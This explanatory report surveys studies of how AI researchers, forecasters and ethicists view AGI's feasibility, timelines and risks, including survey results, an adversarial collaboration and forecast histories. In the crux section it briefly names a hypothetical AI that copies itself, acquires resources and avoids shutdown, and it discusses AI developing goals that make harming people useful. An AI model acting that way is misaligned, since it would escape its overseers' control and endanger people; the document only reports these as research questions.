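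A problem is intractable, roughly, if the work needed to solve it grows exponentially with its size. If a method needs n³ steps for a problem of size n, then at n = 100 it needs a million steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years, too long for any realistic improvement in hardware to make up for.

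The proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions and can keep drawing examples from a source of data. Each example pairs a situation with what a person did in it. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a set length, whose behaviour fits new situations a little more often than guessing would:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n symbols, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that suit the situation. The margin ε(n) may be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1/nᶜ for some constant c. If five of 100 possible behaviours suit the situation, guessing succeeds 5% of the time. With situations of 1,000 symbols and a margin of 1/n, the program has to succeed only 5.1% of the time. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time.

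This is a very low bar, and the argument is that even so nobody can reliably clear it:

1. Complexity theorists already know of a hard problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies examples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to work out which.
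2. Suppose Ingenia has an efficient method for learning from examples. Feed it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. If a perfect program exists, the method should find one that beats a coin toss, and fresh examples will confirm that it does. If no such program exists, the method can't find one.
4. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. Since that problem is intractable, no such method exists.

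(Like most results of this kind, it relies on an unproved but widely believed assumption, that the hardest problems in a class called NP have no efficient solution.)

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the gap in the second step. Ingenia tries to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any process that a computer can run efficiently. A method that can learn human behaviour needn't be able to learn all those other processes, just as a child can learn English without being able to find the pattern in an encrypted message. Van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D for both sources, and their appendix requires the method to work "regardless of the distribution". They prove only that no efficient method can learn everything that is efficiently computable,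 which theorists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows that every step of the proof still works if human behaviour is replaced with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Learning to classify those photographs would then be intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. Since a defender could say that engineers managed it despite its being intractable, Guerzhoy also offers a simpler task, learning to tell whether the average brightness of an image is above or below the middle of the scale. The same proof would make this plainly tractable task intractable too.

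Worst-case results often look alarming in this way. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 theorem about neural networks with only two hidden units. It shows that deciding whether any settings of such a network will fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in NP. Engineers now train vastly larger networks. The theorem is correct, but it is about the hardest possible sets of examples, and the ones people care about are usually easier.

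Van Rooij has pointed out that the proof covers only sources of data that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this rules out far too little, because it still allows data generated by cryptographic functions, which are designed to be unpredictable, and strings of symbols that no human would ever produce. Human behaviour is highly structured. A record of chess moves, for instance, has to obey the rules of chess.

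A better defence might be that people can follow any algorithm, so the record of human behaviour must contain unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy doubts the premise, because human working memory is small. People write down the steps of long calculations, and a learner who can see the steps has an easier job. Nobody could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret, random key used only once, but since that includes other humans, a machine that can't predict them hasn't fallen short of human intelligence.

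The theorem's low bar causes another difficulty. Language models already predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, and their success would need explaining if the theorem applied to actual human behaviour. A defender could correctly answer that intractability concerns how the work grows as situations get longer, so success at any particular length doesn't refute the theorem. But then the theorem doesn't rule out success at the lengths that matter to people, whose lives are finite.

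The proof might still be repairable. Guerzhoy thinks a repair would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to account for the built-in tendencies that make every learning method suit some problems better than others. The networks that first mastered ImageNet, for example, had a design well suited to pictures. People may never find the design that suits general intelligence. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is feasible, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that no one has proved it inevitable. Even a repaired proof would cover only machines that learn from examples of human behaviour, which is narrower than the claim that nobody can feasibly create human-level cognition.

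Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, go further and say that AGI is impossible "for mathematical reasons". They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that runs on a computer. Even if both claims are true, the conclusion follows only if a machine must model the brain to equal human intelligence. Calculators do arithmetic better than people without modelling the brain. Weather forecasters also get useful results from imperfect models of a complex dynamic system.

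Neither of these arguments came from the FAccT and AIES community, and ethics researchers who know the intractability paper don't necessarily rely on its theorem. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the paper four times in their main argument, for its criticism of the concept of AGI and of the field's scientific standards, but they never use it to claim that AGI can't be built.

### How far a few authors speak for a community

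The same few people appear in nearly every account of what AI ethicists think about AGI, and they are easy to find because they chose to write about it. Ethicists who write about AGI mostly do so to object to something, so those with no objection or no opinion are missing from the literature. They might not answer a survey for much the same reason.

Genre also affects whether researchers give forecasts. AI Now writes to persuade governments, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call their work a position paper. People who want politicians to stop thinking about AGI have little to gain from saying when they expect it. Joint statements hide differences too. The sixteen people who agreed that AGI is a bad goal for the field may disagree about whether anyone will reach it.

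The most outspoken members of a research community may not represent its views. When Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural-language processing, Bender's own field, in 2022, respondents split almost evenly on the importance of AGI. They also split evenly on whether language models understand language, a question on which Bender is known for her firm position. Respondents misjudged their own colleagues' views, and an outsider relying on five or six well-known texts is unlikely to do better.

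A larger sample of papers would help. The obvious starting point is the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have already collected. Someone would have to draw papers at random, because searching for "AGI" would find mostly people who wanted to talk about it. They would also have to decide whether a paper with sixteen authors counts once or sixteen times, and whether a researcher who publishes every year counts more than one who published once.

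Most of the sampled papers would take no position on AGI. If 5% did, a sample of 1,000 would yield only 50 useful papers, and any percentage based on them would have a margin of error of up to about 14 points either way. Two people would have to sort the papers independently, with separate categories for "the concept is empty", "it can't be built", "not with these methods", "it shouldn't be built" and "it distracts us". A paper could belong in several categories.

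Some of the agreement between the two people could be due to chance. If each marked 85% of papers at random as taking no position, they would still agree about whether a paper takes a position 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that the two people achieve. If they agreed on 90% of papers, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, which is decent but much less impressive than 90% sounds.

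Even a perfect version of this study would measure what researchers publish rather than what they believe, and it would be simpler to ask them. AI Impacts could add FAccT and AIES to the venues whose authors it surveys, report those authors' answers separately, and let people answer that the question makes no sense, as the 2022 survey of language researchers did.

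## Does belief in AGI explain which dangers researchers worry about?

Belief in AGI explains only a little of what researchers worry about. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5% of researchers who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, though this was about five times the share among those who disagreed. A smaller study brought together people who disagreed sharply about whether AI would wipe out humanity, and both sides gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving this century.

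### Who thinks AGI is inevitable?

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, before the first reasoning models came out. The 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysis covers only the 4,260 who finished it and consented, about 4% of those invited.

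These were AI researchers in general, 77% of them at universities or research organisations. Some may study AI's effects on society, but the results don't show them separately. The team also drew its papers from four technical categories, not the server's computers and society category, where many AI-ethics papers appear.

Just over half of the respondents (51%) agreed that AGI "is inevitable", 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't define AGI, and Tech Brew (2025) noted that the question gave no date either. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2300 could both have agreed.

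"Inevitable" is a much stronger word than "possible". Ines, the invented researcher who tests hiring software, expects AGI in 2055 but thinks governments could stop it. She would have to disagree with the statement, so O'Donovan and colleagues would count her among the "AGI non-believers". A campaigner who wants a worldwide ban on AGI and thinks one could work would also disagree, even if he were terrified of it. The 24% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share who think AGI is impossible than to an estimate of that share.

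### What the two sides worry about

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories for each answer. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). For a few worries, they compared people who thought AGI inevitable with people who didn't:

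| Greatest worry | Everyone | AGI is inevitable | AGI is not inevitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk; alignment and control | 3.4%; 4.0% | 5% | 1% |
| Hype | 5.1% | 2% | 10% |
| Privacy | 4.0% | 5% | 2% |

The top row is ambiguous because the paper gives a single pair of figures for two separate categories, existential risk and alignment. The figures probably apply to each category separately, in which case up to 10% of believers named at least one of the two. If only 5% of believers and 1% of non-believers had named either worry, the undecided quarter of the sample would have had to name them much more often than the believers did (about 18% of the time, if nobody named both), which seems unlikely.

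Either way, the difference is too large to be chance. About 1,900 believers and 900 non-believers probably answered the question, so 5% and 1% come to roughly 95 and 9 people. If the 5% applies to existential risk alone, about three-quarters of those who put existential risk first thought AGI was inevitable. If a researcher fears extinction above all, you can infer a good deal about what they believe about AGI, but you can infer very little in the other direction.

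If everyone in the sample had thought AGI inevitable, and had shared the worries of those who already thought so, the share naming existential risk would have risen from 3.4% to about 5%, still well below the share naming misinformation.

Most respondents who thought AGI inevitable don't seem especially pessimistic about AI in general. Only 9% of all respondents thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Even if all of them also thought AGI inevitable, they would make up less than a fifth of the believers.

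Believers in AGI were more afraid of extinction, and also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This makes sense, since a person who expects AI to become enormously powerful has more to fear and more to hope for from it. Across the whole sample, Tech Brew reports, 29% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible and about four in ten opposed it.

The result for hype is less informative than it looks, because naming hype is partly another way of expressing doubt about AGI. Anyone who doubts that AGI is coming will think that companies exaggerate when they promise it. The complaint also comes from insiders, since people working in firms were more likely to name hype than people in universities (7% against 4%).

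Believers in AGI named privacy as a danger more than twice as often as non-believers, the opposite of what we would expect if belief in AGI drew researchers' attention away from present harms. With about 50 categories compared on five characteristics, a dozen or so differences could look significant by luck, but this one's p-value of 0.00002 is too small for luck to explain. Perhaps people who think AI is powerful also think it is good at spying on them. The result only partly answers the AI Now Institute and others who call AGI a distraction, since they are mostly concerned with governments and funders. O'Donovan and colleagues mention no comparison of how often believers and non-believers named bias, a central subject of AI ethics. They do report that women were twice as likely as men to name it (8% against 4%), a gap the same size as the one between believers and non-believers over existential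 risk.

### What a "greatest worry" leaves out

A researcher asked for their greatest worry can name only one, even if they have others. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance but is certain that AI will flood elections with fake videos might well name the videos. The median respondent to the 2023 AI Impacts survey did give extinction or permanent disempowerment a 5% chance. That result and the UCL result can both be true of the same people, though they are often quoted as if they conflict.

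The UCL team sometimes reads more into its 3% figure. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, answers that the survey "suggests not". Karanam then adds that the 3% doesn't capture all the concern, because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

The size of that group depends on how the answers are sorted. The team filed one respondent's answer, "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety," under unspecified safety fears rather than existential risk. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment together make up 12% of answers, minus any counted twice. That would put the group roughly level with malicious use. But 12% overstates fear about future AI, because some of the alignment answers were about decisions that people already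 hand to machines. The true share is between 3% and 12%, so at least 88% of researchers are more worried about something else.

O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that half the sample thinks AGI is inevitable. Knowing that someone worries most about what criminals will do with AI doesn't tell us how capable they expect it to become.

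### Forecasters who agreed about AGI and disagreed about extinction

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, separates feasibility from danger better than the UCL survey does, because each of its 22 participants gave forecasts of both. The study was an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds, and it ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

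The eleven "concerned" participants were AI-safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The eleven "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two experts, had in an earlier tournament given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

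The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse so deep that for a million years there were fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. "Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, which is close to the usual meaning of AGI. The median forecasts were:

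| Forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Powerful AI built by 2100 but not widely used | 4% | 20.4% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
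| Severe harm from AI by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

("Severe harm" includes extinction, the loss of half the population, and a large fall in human well-being.)

If a catastrophe of this kind requires powerful AI, its probability is

*f* × *d*

where *f* is the chance of powerful AI by 2100 and *d* is the chance that it then causes a catastrophe before 2100. For the concerned group, *d* comes to 20% ÷ 88%, or about 23%. For the sceptics it is 0.12% ÷ 90%, or about 0.13%. (Dividing one median by another is only a rough method, but the contrast is far too large to depend on it.) If the sceptics adopted the concerned group's forecast for powerful AI, their estimate of the risk would fall very slightly. Doubt about whether anyone will build powerful AI this century therefore explains none of the gap between the groups.

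### How much timing explains

The groups' expected dates for powerful AI could still matter a lot. Someone who gives it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 might expect it in 2035 or in 2090, and arrival in 2090 would leave much less time for a catastrophe before 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues list timelines among the main sources of disagreement, especially the time until AI far surpasses humans in everything that matters, but they don't calculate how much of the gap timelines explain.

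The groups' forecasts of severe harm were 27 percentage points apart for the period to 2100, but only 10 points apart over a thousand years. This suggests that nearly two-thirds of that disagreement was about when the harm would come. The result doesn't apply directly to extinction, which the sceptics thought much less likely than other kinds of harm. It also concerns the date of the harm rather than the date of AGI.

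The sceptics expected a long delay between powerful AI and AI that runs the world. Some argued that the tasks hardest to automate would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Others thought that robots would lag behind software, or that powerful AI would be too expensive or too tightly restricted to spread. Three of the eleven said AI would never displace humans as the main force in the world. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, says it would still like to understand this delay better.

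### What eight weeks of discussion left unsettled

The participants looked for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer together. The best one was whether METR or a similar testing group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of about 23 points. If testers found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, widening the gap to 30 points. If testers didn't find them, Yael would come down to 19.4%, narrowing it to 19. Between them they gave the discovery about a 22% chance, so on average they would end up roughly 21.5 points apart. The best crux the project found would therefore reduce their disagreement by about a twentieth,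 mostly because Yael would be less worried if testers didn't find the abilities.

Progress in AI's abilities was mostly a weak crux. For example, ten participants said that AI-driven economic growth above 15% a year would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that something dangerous was coming.

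Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. They differed on whether advanced AI would develop goals that made killing people useful, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to early signs of danger. The sceptics thought a catastrophe before 2100 would require too many separate things to go wrong, while the concerned group thought avoiding one would require too many to go right. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics found it extraordinary to claim that AI would end a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group found it extraordinary to claim that humans would go on living safely beside something cleverer than themselves.

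The concerned group and the sceptics also trusted different people. If several leading alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned group would become much less worried, but the median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate at all. The sceptics would learn most from hearing that other superforecasters had changed their minds.

Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project. Three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, so the sceptics' arguments hadn't caused these changes. The journal version, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), covers two such studies and concludes that neither group changed its long-term estimates. Scholars who take part in adversarial collaborations often report more movement. According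 to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

One reader of the institute's summary suggested that the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because anyone who predicts a break with the past can't use the past as evidence. Another reader replied that this was probably the explanation, but that it didn't make the arguments any better. This reader thought a long argument probably isn't good enough if it fails to persuade people chosen for their record of good predictions. That is a fair point about long arguments, but it relies too heavily on the superforecasters' record, which comes mostly from questions about politics over two years or less. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades. On AI,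 the superforecasters' record isn't impressive even over short periods. In the 2022 tournament, they expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

### Do the results apply to AI-ethics researchers?

The sceptics were not AI-ethics researchers, so their 90% forecast for powerful AI is not evidence of what ethics researchers expect. The organisers chose them because they gave low estimates of extinction risk and were pleasant to argue with.

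The superforecasters' objections also differed from those of the best-known ethics writers. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises in such debates into definitional, factual, causal and moral. The superforecasters mostly disputed causal premises, such as whether a powerful AI would want to harm anyone and whether it could. The ethics writers more often dispute definitional and moral premises: what AGI means, whether anyone should build it, and whose problems deserve attention first. Eight weeks of discussing METR's tests would probably change their views even less than it changed the superforecasters'.

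A person can be nearly certain that powerful AI is coming and still think it very unlikely to wipe out humanity, so an ethics researcher who dismisses the risk of extinction may still think AGI is possible. People who give a low estimate of that risk may also be worried about it. One sceptic said that for people like him "a 1% risk is a high risk", and several other sceptics found their own forecasts worryingly high.

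### How much can feasibility account for?

Being sure that AGI can't be built is enough to explain why someone doesn't worry about it, because if *f* is zero, then *f* × *d* is zero however dangerous AGI would be. But at most about a quarter of the UCL sample is sure of this, and probably far fewer, since "not inevitable" also covers many other opinions.

For everyone else, *d* varies much more than *f*. The two groups of forecasters gave almost the same value of *f*, but their values of *d* differed by a factor of about 170. Field's survey suggests the same, since whether people saw AI as a tool or as an agent with its own goals had little to do with whether they thought current methods would produce AGI. Differences in timelines probably explain a substantial part of the disagreement about this century, but less of the disagreement about longer periods. Two people who agree on the size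 of the risk may still rank it differently, because one may care more about harms that are certain and already happening.

Someone who doubts that AGI will arrive can still see more danger in it than someone who expects it. A person who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving this century, and a one-in-five chance of ending in catastrophe if it does, puts the overall risk at 4%. The median superforecaster among those sceptical of AI risk thinks powerful AI is almost certain to arrive, but puts the risk at less than a thirtieth of that.

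## How did views change as reasoning models and agents arrived?

A broad panel of experts has raised its expectations of AI only slightly since capable agents arrived. Some prominent safety forecasters have changed their views much more, moving their AGI forecasts several years later during 2025 and then earlier again during 2026. No survey has measured a change among AI-ethics researchers.

Most of the AGI surveys people quote are older than the systems people now argue about. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, dates the first reasoning models to September 2024. By his account, agents already existed but many people only found them reliable enough to use in late 2025, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows where the main surveys fall relative to those two dates. It includes three rounds, or "waves", of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP),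 which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025.

| Survey | Who answered | Answers collected | Already released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Language-processing researchers | May–June 2022 | Neither |
| AI Impacts | AI researchers | June–August 2022 | Neither |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Safety researchers and sceptical forecasters | April–May 2023 | Neither |
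| AI Impacts | AI researchers | October 2023 | Neither |
| AE Studio | Alignment researchers | Early 2024 | Neither |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | AI researchers | June–July 2024 | Neither |
| Field | Safety researchers, academics, industry | Probably second half of 2024 | Uncertain |
| AAAI | AI researchers | Between summer 2024 and spring 2025 | Uncertain |
| AI Impacts, as reported by Todd | AI researchers | December 2024 | Reasoning models |
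| LEAP, first wave | Mixed experts, superforecasters, public | June–August 2025 | Reasoning models |
| LEAP, fourth wave | The same panel | 20 November–20 December 2025 | Reasoning models, with agents just arriving |
| Survey of AI safety leaders | Safety leaders | February 2026 | Both |
| LEAP, eighth wave | The same panel | 20 April–11 May 2026 | Both |

The 2047 date for human-level AI and the finding that half of AI researchers think AGI is inevitable both reflect opinion from before reasoning models existed. Only two of these surveys were conducted entirely after capable agents arrived. One covers safety leaders, and in the other, fewer than a quarter of the experts are academic computer scientists.

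Reasoning models don't seem to have changed many minds at first. Todd reports that in December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The 2023 answers had pointed to 2050. The two figures may not combine people's answers in the same way, so researchers may not have become more doubtful, but they had clearly not become much more hopeful. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow.

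### What changed in the systems

The most cited measure is METR's "time horizon", the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts it at about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours for the latest public models, doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

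Wiblin gives several reasons not to take this to mean that the model can do 27 hours of work in any job. The tasks are mostly in software, where a computer can often check the result, so companies can train models intensively. The people who set the benchmark times were new to the code, and someone who worked on it every day might be much faster. A model that succeeds half the time overall can also fail some tasks every time. METR's rule of thumb is that a model always completes a third of the tasks as long as its time horizon, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest, so letting it try again helps only with the middle third.

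The agents of late 2025 surprised people partly because steady progress in reliability can suddenly make an agent useful. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of tasks that require 100 steps without a mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9%, it finishes 90%. An Epoch AI index that combines about 40 tests fits this explanation. The index had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, so a special leap in late 2025 isn't needed to explain the surprise.

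In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed agents as "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later he compared them to a powerful alien tool. He had changed his mind about existing systems, which people often confuse with giving a new date for AGI.

### A panel that answers the same question twice

LEAP is the best available evidence on whether experts changed their minds, because it surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its white paper, reports 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the organisers weight to match the US population. More than half of the experts are economists or policy specialists, so their median isn't the view of people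 who build AI.

The eighth wave included questions about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

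The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a date of 2047.

It's easy to misread the 2050 date, because it leaves out the futures in which AGI doesn't come this century. To include them, multiply each chance by 0.8:

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
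|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This date is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions, but it is closer than 2050 to what people usually mean by a timeline.

The safety leaders' median in February 2026 was 2033, some 24 years earlier. Different definitions probably explain only part of that gap, because each is stricter than the other in some ways. The leaders' AGI had to do physical jobs and cost less than people, but it could fail at nearly a tenth of all roles, while LEAP's has to succeed in every office occupation. LEAP members also had to guess when their colleagues would agree that AGI exists, so a member who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks agreement will take another ten years would answer 2050.

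The institute gives no earlier answers to the AGI question, so despite the title of its article, these dates can't show whether anyone's timeline changed. The question that it did repeat was about AI's impact by 2040. Panelists spread their probabilities over the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which a "technology of the decade", such as the credit card, is level 7, a "technology of the century", such as electricity, is level 8, and the rise of humans is level 10. The average levels they expected were:

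| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These changes are small, given that agents went from a disappointment to a standard tool for programmers during the same nine months. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% went up by more than one, and 11% came down by more than one. In the first wave, the experts gave an average chance of 63% that AI would reach at least level 8, and by the eighth this had risen to 70%. Their average for level 9 or above rose only from 32% to 35%. Many of them seem to have become surer that AI will matter a great deal, but not much more likely to expect something unprecedented.

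Superforecasters moved towards the experts, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. The gap between experts and the public grew. Neither result is much evidence about AGI dates, since AI could have as much impact as electricity without matching professionals in every office job.

The eighth wave also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the institute's article doesn't list the answers. Wiblin describes the obstacles that people in the industry were discussing in October 2025. Some thought AI would have to become 100 times more reliable before it could do important jobs. Others thought it needed to keep learning after training, or to develop more as animals do. Agents then became useful without visible progress on continual learning, so useful agents didn't require it, though AGI still might. Wiblin treats the gap between neatly specified work and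 messy work, such as running a shop, as one of the main open questions. AI that speeds up AI research could do more than any other factor to bring AGI forward, and safety forecasters now argue about it too.

### Did the panel expect too little?

LEAP members have tended to underestimate progress on tests. In the survey's fourth wave, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of the 15 problems, while the previous best models had each solved one and together had solved three. The forecast was still badly wrong, but with so few problems, solving a few more made a big difference to the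 score.

The eighth wave offers a better check because experts predicted when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Their median was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, about 2.4 doublings short of eight hours. METR's time horizon doubled every seven months before mid-2024 and more recently every four months, so models would reach eight hours around September 2027 at the older pace and in early 2027 at the newer one. (Both rates come from tasks that models complete half the time, so this assumes that the 80% measure grows equally fast.) The median expert therefore expected progress to slow considerably. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to the 3.4 hours that experts had predicted for the end of the year.

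These errors are a reason to trust the panel less on near-term progress. They are only a weak reason to move its AGI date earlier, because Epoch AI's analysis found that people who expected AGI sooner forecast test scores about as well as people who expected it later.

### When a share of votes became a probability

One widely reported LEAP result from 2025 was wrong as first published. The institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The panel had actually estimated what percentage of LEAP members would, at the end of 2030, say that the slow, moderate or rapid scenario best matched reality.

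Two people could both answer 23% and believe different things. Suppose one panelist, Dev, is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of his colleagues to call it rapid anyway. Another, Elif, thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. The survey records 23% for both, although only Elif sees any chance of rapid progress. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

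The original wording also omitted the words "best matching", which matter because the panel had to choose one of three scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI does about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and household robots load dishwashers. Panelists who expected less progress than this still had to pick "slow".

Readers raised these problems in November 2025. One of the report's authors defended treating the answers as probabilities, arguing that judgements about what a crowd will say can stand in for judgements about the world. The institute still changed the report by early December to describe the 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The later AGI question also depends on what other panelists will say, but it avoids this mistake because panelists directly estimate the probability that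 more than half will agree.

### The authors of "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have published the most detailed record of how their AGI forecasts changed. The dates below are the years by which each thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, where AGI means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most of the dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Those for April 2026 are adjusted by the shift of about a year and a half reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

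| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In November 2026 the whole team gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Newspapers made the 2025 shift to later forecasts look bigger than it was. Several treated 2027 as the old prediction in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) and compared it with a newer median. But in a note added that November, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was only the single most likely year, and that their medians were later. For example, if AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 10% chance in each of the next several years, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030. A journalist who compared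 those two dates would report a three-year delay even though nobody had changed their forecast.

Lifland and Kokotajlo changed their forecasts by different amounts and for different reasons. Lifland moved his date later in July 2025, after correcting the team's model and seeing evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that events were running somewhat slower than in the scenario. In April 2026 both moved their dates earlier, mainly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo also changed an assumption. He had thought AI would need to complete tasks that take a person about three years, 80% of the time, before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. After using or seeing the work of Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced this to one year, so the same measurements now implied an earlier date.

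Some of the older changes in forecast dates came from changes in what was being forecast. In the project's history, Kokotajlo's date falls from 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November. The 2050 date is a rough conversion of his forecast for machines that can do everything people can. The 2030 date was for a "point of no return", after which people could no longer change the outcome. The 2027 date he gave in November 2023 was for automating 99% of the jobs people then did remotely. He was probably becoming more confident that AGI was near, but the graph can't show how much more confident.

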